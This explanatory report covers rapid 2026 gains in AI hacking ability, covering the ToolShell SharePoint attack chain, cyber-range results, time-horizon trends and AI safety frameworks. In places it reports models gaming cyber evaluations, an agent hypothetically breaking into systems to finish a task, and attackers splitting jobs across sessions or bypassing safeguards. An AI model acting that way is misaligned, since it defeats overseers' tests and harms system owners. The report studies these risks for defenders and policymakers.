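# Rapid gains in AI hacking ability: why safety researchers find them alarming, and the thresholds AI companies use to respond

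## How cyberattacks work and what an AI safety framework is

Offensive cyber capability is an AI model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, or to break into them. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, became much better at this during 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In September OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level that none of its earlier models had reached. Many safety researchers worry about both the ability and how fast it arrived. AI companies respond through published policies known as safety frameworks.

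### One attack from start to finish

In July 2025, several groups of attackers broke into organisations through SharePoint, a Microsoft product for storing and sharing documents. The attacks affected only servers that organisations ran themselves, not Microsoft's cloud version. Security researchers call the case ToolShell.

The attack started with two vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. The researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa demonstrated them on 16 May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, according to the timeline in Greenbone's *ToolShell*. One flaw, as the security company Rapid7 describes it, let a visitor skip the login check. The other, in how SharePoint unpacked data from outside, let that data run as program code. Together they let a stranger run commands on the server. An attack that links several flaws this way is called an exploit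 chain.

A vulnerability is a flaw that gives an attacker an opening, and an exploit is the working code, or series of steps, that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be the hard part. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every major video service relies on. A specially built video makes the program write a few bytes outside its proper memory and crash. The researchers thought it would be hard to do more with the flaw than cause a crash. But Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, point out that a crash an attacker can cause at will proves that the attacker has located the flaw and knows what triggers it. The attacker then builds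 "primitives", small dependable abilities such as reading or overwriting memory that should be out of reach, and combines them to take control of the machine. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, write that what concerned them most about Mythos Preview was its skill at these later steps.

On 8 July, Microsoft issued a patch, an update meant to repair a flaw. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025), a notice from the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists another vulnerability that let attackers bypass the patch for one of the original two. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (2025) reports that security firms began to notice an influx of attacks about ten days after the update.

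A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who maintain the software, so no fix exists. An N-day is a publicly known vulnerability, usually with a fix that many systems have not yet installed. ToolShell does not fit neatly into either category. Its two original flaws became N-days on 8 July, but the way around the patch was new, and early accounts described zero-day attacks. Eye Security, a firm that had reported the campaign in its first days, later corrected its account in an update to *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025), writing that the intrusions of 17 to 19 July seem to have used the original two flaws. According to a later Rapid7 report, attackers moved quickly to the new variants. The first wave was therefore probably an N-day attack on flaws that already had a fix, though a faulty one.

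N-days are dangerous even though a fix exists, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. They compare the software before and after the update and work backwards from what changed; Xiao and colleagues call the patch a roadmap to the bug. Six days after Microsoft's update, the security firm CODE WHITE announced that it had reproduced the whole chain with a single request to the server, as Tenable (2025) recorded. Anyone who has not installed a working fix by the time attackers can do the same is exposed. The 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax is a clear example. Fortune (2018), reporting the findings of a US government audit, traced it to one internet-facing server with out-of-date software. The intruders found unencrypted login details in a database, used them to open other databases, and went unnoticed for 76 days.

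Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempts to exploit SharePoint to 7 July, a day before the patch, and describes what one group, Storm-2603, did after breaking in. The group left a small program on the server that accepted commands over the web. It checked what the account it had captured was allowed to do, then raised its privileges, going from limited rights to full control of the machine. It switched off the antivirus software and set up other ways back in, so that repairing the original hole would not shut it out. It took passwords from the server's memory and used them to reach other computers on the network. Finally, it changed the central settings through which an organisation manages its Windows machines, and used them to spread ransomware, software that encrypts the victim's files and demands payment to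 unlock them.

Other intruders wanted information. Microsoft names two groups linked to the Chinese state, both with a history of espionage. Attackers also copied the servers' cryptographic keys. MITRE's *SharePoint ToolShell Exploitation* (2025) explains that they could use these keys to forge data that the server would accept as genuine. Microsoft therefore told customers to replace the keys as well as install the new update. Rapid7 reports that researchers confirmed more than 400 compromised servers between 17 and 21 July, and that over 8,000 were still exposed at that point. MITRE lists victims in finance, education, energy and healthcare on three continents.

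### Why every stage counts

A hardened target is a system that its owners have patched and protected with several layers of defence. For SharePoint, for example, CISA advises installing the updates, switching on the scanning of incoming content, running antivirus software on every server, and taking a public-facing server offline if the scanning will not work there. How much protection makes a system "hardened" is a matter of judgement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that there is little consensus on best practice in security. This vagueness matters because several companies' thresholds depend on whether a model can defeat well-defended systems.

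Layers help because an attacker has to get through all the stages. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put this as a formula. If p₁ is the chance that the first stage succeeds, p₂ the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on for K stages, then the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K

Help at the weakest stage of an attack raises the chance of success far more than the same help spread over stages the attackers can already manage. Suppose, in an invented example, that a gang must complete six stages and has a 90% chance at each of five but only a 10% chance of writing the exploit. The attack succeeds about 6% of the time. If a tool raises the chance of writing the exploit to 90% as well, the attack succeeds about 53% of the time.

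Gaining entry works differently, because an attacker needs only one way in. If a deceptive email succeeds with probability a and a software flaw with probability b, and the two are independent, the chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is higher than either alone. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the model gives every attacker the same odds at a given stage and ignores correlation between stages. In practice, someone who writes good exploits is probably also good at moving through a network.

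For a long time, the main limit on advanced cyberattacks was how few people had the skills to carry them out and how much work those people could do in a day. Xiao and colleagues write that lack of expertise held back exploit development more than any other step. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, makes a similar point about advanced attacks generally.

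### From language model to agent

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a store of notes, and let it use them to pursue a goal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the tools and the connecting code "scaffolding". The agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, the scaffolding runs it and returns the result to the model as new text, and the model writes the next command. The loop doesn't require a person, so it can go on for hours.

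Carlini and colleagues used a surprisingly simple set-up to find vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off computing environment with no internet connection, and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess. It repeated this until it either produced a bug report with a demonstration or concluded that there was no flaw to find. To search more of the code, the researchers first had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, then ran many copies in parallel, each on its own file. A final copy checked whether the reported flaws were real and significant. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by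 morning.

To break into a live network, an agent also has to remember which machines it has seen and what it has tried, and drop approaches that aren't working. Irregular found that the models of late 2025 were good at individual commands but poor at these tasks. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could not yet reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks, but both findings quickly became outdated.

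### The same skill on both sides

Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview's ability to attack software emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, without anyone having to teach it. The same improvements, they write, made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. Specialists call such an ability dual-use, because the search for a vulnerability is the same whether the finder wants to repair it or break in through it. ToolShell provides a small example. Tenable noted that the security researcher Soroush Dalili had help from Google's Gemini model in identifying SharePoint's login flaw.

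This makes hacking ability hard to restrict. An administrator checking whether a server is vulnerable to an attack may ask a model the same question as someone planning that attack. If a developer makes its model refuse all such questions, defenders lose a tool, and Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions could weaken security. Developers can instead restrict who uses a model, and some now reserve certain products for organisations they have vetted. This works only if the model stays on the developer's own computers, because anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it without the developer knowing.

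### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its models. The Frontier Model Forum's report describes the usual parts. The company names the risks it considers severe, most often help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each risk, it defines a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it will require stronger safeguards. It then tests its models to judge whether they have reached that level. If a model has, and could enable serious harm without further safeguards, the company adds them: training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, limiting who may use the model, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

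A safety framework is therefore a conditional promise, made before anyone knows when the condition will be met. A company could tie the promise to what a model can do, how much computing power went into it, or how much harm it is expected to cause. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, while harm is what everybody cares about but is very difficult to estimate. The Forum's report presents capability as a workable compromise, and it is the most common choice for cyber risk.

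The first frameworks were voluntary. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and METR's *Published company policies* lists version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy under September of that year. According to the same list, the policy has since reached version 3.4. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had detailed policies by the time sixteen companies committed to similar measures at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. By the end of 2025 there were twelve published policies, and their contents differed. The 2025 update of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting a model's development in eight.

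California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of contributing to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Developers still set these thresholds themselves and assess their own models against them. The European Union's code of practice asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk.

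### Two routes to harm

The obvious danger is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the model to do harm. In a ToolShell attack carried out this way, Storm-2603 would still choose the victims and collect the ransom, but an AI agent would write the exploit and do the work inside the network. The danger of misuse depends on uplift, which is how much more attackers can do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have.

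The other danger is unauthorised model action, in which a model does something harmful that nobody asked for. An agent given an ordinary task might break into a system because doing so helps it finish. Bengio and colleagues classify such cases as malfunctions rather than malicious use, and Google DeepMind's framework has separate thresholds for misuse and for misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Both dangers involve the same hacking skill, but they need different safeguards, because vetting customers does not stop a model from misbehaving for an honest customer, or inside the company before release. To guard against that, a developer has to confine the model and monitor what it does.

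Rapid gains in AI hacking ability are not necessarily alarming in themselves. The flaws a model finds already existed, people might have found them later anyway, and defenders can buy access to many of the same models. Why, then, does the speed of the gains matter? And what must a developer do differently once its model crosses a threshold the developer set?

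## What counts as a jump in hacking ability, and what the measurements show

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, built a practice attack with 32 steps. As of February 2026, no AI model had completed more than 22 of them. In May, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 in six of ten attempts. Most people would call that a jump, but the word could mean several things, and each meaning leads to a different expectation about the next model.

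A jump could mean a break from the trend, where ability grows more than the earlier rate of progress would predict. If ability had been doubling every five months and a new model was two doublings ahead of that trend, forecasts based on the old rate would be wrong, and researchers would have to work out why.

They could also mean a fast but steady trend. Ability that doubles every five months grows more than fivefold in a year, so each new model can be exactly as capable as forecast and still be far ahead of anything defenders faced a year earlier.

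Or they could mean that steady improvement has let a model complete a whole attack. An intruder who gets through 31 steps and fails at the last one may gain nothing. A model that completes the last step might be only slightly better than its predecessor, but it is the first that can do the damage alone.

### How steady progress completes an attack

Small improvements at each step of an attack compound because the chances of success multiply. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model has the same chance p at each one regardless of what happened before. Its chance of completing the attack is p³², which is about 3% when p is 90%, 38% when p is 97%, and 72% when p is 99%.

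Steady progress on individual steps can therefore look abrupt to anyone who counts only complete attacks. Suppose the failure rate per step starts at 20% and halves every six months. The chance of completing the whole attack starts below 0.1%, then rises to 3% after six months, 19% after a year, 44% after eighteen months and 67% after two years.

Real attacks don't follow this arithmetic closely, mostly because it leaves out recovery from errors. An agent that notices a failed step can try again. If it gets one more try with the same 90% chance, its reliability per step rises to 99%, and its chance of completing the attack goes from 3% to 72% with no improvement in the underlying skill. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes a test built around long attack scenarios, reports that earlier models often failed to fix errors that their own actions had caused. AISI writes that many of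 them levelled off quickly, so a bigger computing budget did little to improve their results.

The calculation also assumes that the model has the same chance of completing each step in every run. A model might instead understand the network in half its runs and complete each step 99% of the time, but get confused in the other half and complete each step only 81% of the time. Its average is still 90%, yet it completes the whole attack in about 36% of runs, because its success rate stays at 99% throughout the runs in which it understands the network.

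The steps also differ in difficulty. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the 32-step attack and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether such stalls happen because a model lacks the skill for one particular step or because it loses track of a long operation. If a single step is the obstacle, a model that learns it may suddenly complete many of the later steps too.

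Results from 2025 fit this picture fairly well. On Irregular's private test suite, scores on easy and medium tasks rose steadily over eighteen months, while scores on hard tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025 and then climbed to about 60% by late autumn. The hard tasks require a model to chain several vulnerabilities together or work out undocumented protocols. Compounding is probably only part of the explanation, since Irregular attributes the gains to better reasoning, training data and scaffolding, and its data points average different models with different set-ups.

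OpenAI saw an even quicker rise on capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the main reason was the model's ability to work for long periods. That would make sense if persistence and second attempts matter as much as raw skill. Two scores can't establish a trend, though, and a capture-the-flag puzzle is much shorter than an intrusion.

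### Two simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and the attack on it has 32 steps. A second range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and simulates an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. In both, the model starts with a foothold inside the network.

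*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Given the same number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, each model generation did better than the one before. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the corporate network, and Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later, completed 9.8. The best single run by any model completed 22 steps. On the industrial system, the newest models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps and never completed more than three.

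Models also performed better with more computing power per run. Each tenfold increase in tokens improved performance by roughly the same amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off. The person running the model needed no particular skill to get them. A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, according to AISI.

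In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI had tested in April completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, a model that truly succeeds half the time could easily score either three or six, so these results are only weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5. They do show that both models could finish The Last Ones, which no model in the earlier paper had done.

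The simple formula gives a rough estimate of how much the models improved. If every run ended at its first failed step, an average of 9.8 steps would correspond to a reliability of about 91% per step, and six completions in ten to about 98%. The failure rate per step would have dropped from 9% to just under 2%, and the chance of completing the attack would have risen from about 5% to 60%. Some of the difference comes from larger token limits, because the 9.8-step average is for runs of 10 million tokens and AISI allowed up to 100 million in its later tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, reports that no model the institute tested could finish The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens.

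Compounding explains less of the result on Cooling Tower, which has seven steps. A model that is 90% reliable at each step would finish about half the time. To go from never passing the third step to finishing three times in ten, a model must either get much better at individual steps or get past one step that had blocked all the others.

AISI notes that the ranges in these tests had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. The testers had also planted a chain of vulnerabilities in the network, so a route to the goal was certain to exist. The lack of defenders matters because an agent can fail and try again without being caught. The agent described earlier, with a 90% chance of success at each step and one retry, has a 72% chance of completing all 32 steps. If a security team catches it after one in five of its failed attempts, that chance falls to about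 40%. If the team catches it after half of them, the chance falls to 16%.

Matin made a similar point about attacks that depend on long trial and error, saying in December 2025 that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". That judgement was about earlier models and may not hold for ones that make fewer mistakes. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations must move past capture-the-flag puzzles and passive targets to environments with active defenders. AISI said in May that it was adding defences to its ranges.

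### How fast the trend is

The success rate on a single cyber range is a poor measure of how fast models are improving, because it stays at zero for a long time and then rises steeply. AISI uses time horizons instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

The method works like this. AISI has a suite of self-contained hacking tasks, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Each task has an estimate of how long a cybersecurity expert would need. AISI timed real experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the others. It then runs a model on every task with at most 2.5 million tokens each, and works out the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the answer was 16 minutes.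 Finally, it takes the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the starting date, t is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time. A smaller D means faster progress.

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) first appeared. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. In May, AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends, but it gave no new doubling time.

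AISI then found that the doubling time depends on how many tokens a model can use. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Making the February trend 60% steeper would give a doubling time of roughly three months, but AISI fitted the steeper line to a different set of models and did not give a figure in months. The larger budget also raised the horizon of the best models from about two hours to about 14 hours.

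Longer tasks use more tokens. In AISI's data, agents use thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's. A limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore starts to cut models off on tasks that take a person around an hour. Newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones did, so a low limit understates their ability more and makes progress look slower than it is.

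Others have measured the same trend separately. Peters (2025) applied the method to five public sets of hacking tasks in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, which he called a rough research note. The firm Lyptus Research ran a larger study with ten professional security experts, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

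For comparison, METR measures time horizons mainly on software engineering. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the long-run trend, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the rate as of November 2026. The latter also reports that, on a new and harder set of tasks, public models can now succeed half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours. In March 2025, the figure was about an hour.

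| Estimate | Tasks | Period or date | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Hacking | Five years to July 2025 | About 5 months | 5 times |
| AISI | Hacking | Estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 3 times |
| AISI | Hacking | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months | 6 times |
| Lyptus Research (The Decoder) | Hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2 times |
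| Lyptus Research (The Decoder) | Hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4 times |
| METR | Mostly software | 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues | Mostly software | Estimate of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The estimates differ partly because they use different success rates and token limits. But the recent doubling times for hacking are all about five to six months or shorter, and both Lyptus Research and AISI found that progress had sped up. The software figures aren't fully independent evidence, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists cybersecurity among its task types.

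Doubling times are also more trustworthy than the horizons they are calculated from. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every task really takes people twice as long as the testers thought, every model's horizon doubles and the slope of the trend line stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

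The human times are rough estimates. AISI estimated in its paper on the ranges that an expert would need 14 hours for The Last Ones, but in later posts it put the time at about 20 hours.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

Testers need tasks that a model fails in order to find the length at which its success falls to 80%. By May 2026, AISI was running short of such tasks. The longest task in its suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit.

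A test in this condition is saturated. A model that could handle 20-hour tasks and one that could handle 200-hour tasks would both get nearly everything right, and the estimates of their horizons would have almost no upper bound. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons. It kept the limit partly for that reason, so the tests could still measure the newest models only by restricting their performance. Even the 14-hour horizon that AISI gives for the larger budget is an extrapolation, because it is longer than any task in the suite as it stood in May.

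METR had run into the same difficulty a few months earlier. Cotra writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A model released the next month could have been three times better and still fallen inside that range.

Saturation hides gains and can also create false jumps. If models keep improving after they reach a test's top score, the improvement doesn't show until a harder test arrives, and then it appears all at once. Harder tests can also saturate quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's next range, Zero Energy, but that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. When results go from no successes to all successes between one model and the next, they give little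 idea of how far apart the two models are. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

Tests can also overstate a model's hacking ability if the model reaches the answer through a shortcut the testers didn't intend. In July 2026, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

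### Trend or break

On 4 June 2026, Chris Meserole, the director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the newest models were not a sudden jump. He cites two pieces of evidence in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). First, a group of researchers forecast in early 2025 that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview scored 93%, which Meserole calls only slightly above the projection. Second, AI agents found one vulnerability in the database program SQLite in 2024, 15 zero-days in open-source software in the spring of 2025, and about 20 more that summer.

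The forecast is good evidence that someone watching general software ability should have expected strong models in 2026, but it is weaker evidence about hacking. SWE-bench Verified measures bug fixing, and its scores can't go above 100%, so gains near the top look small. Going from 80% to 93%, for example, means cutting the number of failed tasks by almost two-thirds. The list of discoveries is also weak evidence of a trend, because such counts depend heavily on how much code people search and how much they spend on the search. The counts of 15 and 20 were followed by the thousands of flaws that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The two models in question also came from members of the Forum.

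AISI measured hacking directly, and the two models scored clearly above the trend line. In a later post on open-weight models, AISI called the two models' results some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since it began testing. In May it wrote that it could not yet tell whether the results were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

The two positions are less opposed than they look. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's data on software tasks, the doubling time since late 2024 fell only from 4.2 months to 4.0. The model was therefore close to the trend in general software work but well above it in hacking. One plausible explanation is that a modest gain in general ability produced a larger one in hacking, which requires getting a long series of steps right. That would fit Anthropic's account that hacking skill was a by-product of general improvements in coding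 and reasoning. However, the software result is not strong evidence against a break in the trend, because METR's test was so close to saturation that it could hardly have registered one.

Judging whether a gain was unusually large requires a scale on which equal distances mean equal gains, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI research doesn't have one. A few extra points on a benchmark could reflect a huge gain in ability or a trivial one. Time horizons have the same weakness. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

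Sonnet 4.5, with its 16-minute horizon, was in the middle of the easy stretch. If hacking tasks behave like METR's, some of the acceleration that AISI measured up to February 2026 came from models passing through that stretch. This would be a weaker explanation for the results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were solving tasks of eight hours and more.

A fast trend was therefore well established before Mythos Preview. Compounding explains much of the sudden success on complete attacks. Hacking ability probably also jumped in the spring of 2026, but the size of the jump is hard to measure because the tests reached their upper limit at about the point where they would have shown it. Later evidence does not suggest that progress then returned to its old pace. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months for software tasks, shorter than the roughly four months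 that AISI had calculated from METR's data in May. In December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre titled its own assessment *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

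## The argument that fast progress shortens the time defenders have

A new hacking ability usually appears first in a closed model, which its developer runs on its own computers and can restrict. Attackers get something comparable later. AISI calls the interval preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to act first. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, jointly warned that AI was speeding up cyber threats. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep such abilities away from malicious users.

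The argument that speed is itself dangerous has four premises:

1. An ability that first appears in one laboratory reaches attackers within months.
2. AI models cut the time needed to produce a working exploit.
3. Organisations fix their systems at their own pace, which AI has changed much less.
4. A gain spread over years gives defenders a warning that the same gain within months does not.

If all four claims are true, a fast gain in hacking ability leaves more systems exposed than a slow gain of the same size. The argument holds whether or not progress broke from its trend in 2026, because a steep trend is enough.

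### How an ability reaches attackers

Open-weight models are the easiest route to measure. Researchers take the best model that anyone can download, find the date when closed models first performed equally well, and count the months in between.

In July 2026 AISI put the lag of open-weight models behind closed models in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on an index of hacking ability built by the research group Epoch AI. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged the previous version, GLM-5.2, similar in hacking ability to a closed model four months older. The lag in general ability seems a little shorter, since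 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months for the first part of 2026.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is the newest comparison. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 as a restricted model. Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one range, a small corporate network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Each of Kimi's successful attacks cost about $42. Neither model could finish the Zero Energy range, which GPT-6 Astra has solved, so the best closed models are still ahead. Martin also reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach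 today's closed frontier in 2027.

A steady lag offers defenders limited reassurance, because if open-weight models always trail the frontier by six months, the models attackers can download improve as fast as the frontier does. The gap in ability can also widen if progress speeds up while the lag stays at six months. If the length of tasks models can handle doubles every eight months, the leading model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as a model six months behind can, and this rises to 2.8 times if the length doubles every four months.

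Test scores might exaggerate how much ability has spread. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 attack scenarios. The model refused none but completed only three. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Code that the model remembered from training helped in roughly 80% of the successful runs that the company examined. A model that remembers the original program can notice what the testers changed, but this doesn't help it find a real unknown flaw, because the remembered version contains the flaw too.

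Irregular had seen the same habit in closed models, so it doesn't necessarily distort the comparison with open-weight ones. The three completed scenarios were also the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which might point to a lag of about eight months, longer than the other estimates.

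Attackers who have a model may also be unable to use it at scale. Analysts at the credit-rating agency Moody's, whose report Poireault (2026) covers in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, think high computing costs and restricted access still keep the best models out of large criminal campaigns, but they expect these barriers to be temporary.

Besides open-weight release, hacking ability can spread through distillation, in which a developer sends a very large number of prompts to a stronger "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to produce similar answers. Meserole warns that this transfers the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Developers can't start distilling a model until they can query it, so restricting access to a new model delays this route as well. Developers can also improve a model's hacking ability without distillation. According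 to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

Theft is faster than either. A model's weights are data, and anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model with no lag and without the developer's monitoring. None of the estimates above include theft, because they compare published models.

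Some attackers misuse the closed models. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports Rapid7's finding that attackers have split a malicious job across several AI sessions so that no single session looks suspicious. The open-weight lag is therefore the time until the ability is available without restriction, and determined attackers may get some of that ability sooner.

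Developers can lengthen the lag on purpose. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) still got past those safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts using simple techniques, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI met as little resistance from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of its tasks. About five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and their report on an open-weight model with similar skills. The evidence for the argument's first premise is strong.

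### What a patch reveals

Suppose a program copies a visitor's name into a space that holds 64 characters and never checks how long the name is. The maker fixes this by adding one line that rejects longer names. Anyone who sees the new line knows where the flaw is and that they can trigger it by sending a longer name to a machine that hasn't installed the update.

With open-source software, attackers can read the change directly. With closed software, they have to compare two compiled versions, which is harder because compiled code lacks the names and structure that make source code readable. This work used to take experts weeks. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch in 2017, and that a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw took about two weeks to appear in 2023. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, attackers took a month or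 more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

Xiao and colleagues measured how much of that time AI models save. They took 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript and gave each model the code change, a severity rating, and versions of the program from before and after the fix. The model first had to write a file that crashed the old version but not the new one, then turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret from a file it should not have been able to reach. The models had no internet access, and Anthropic had turned its safeguards off.

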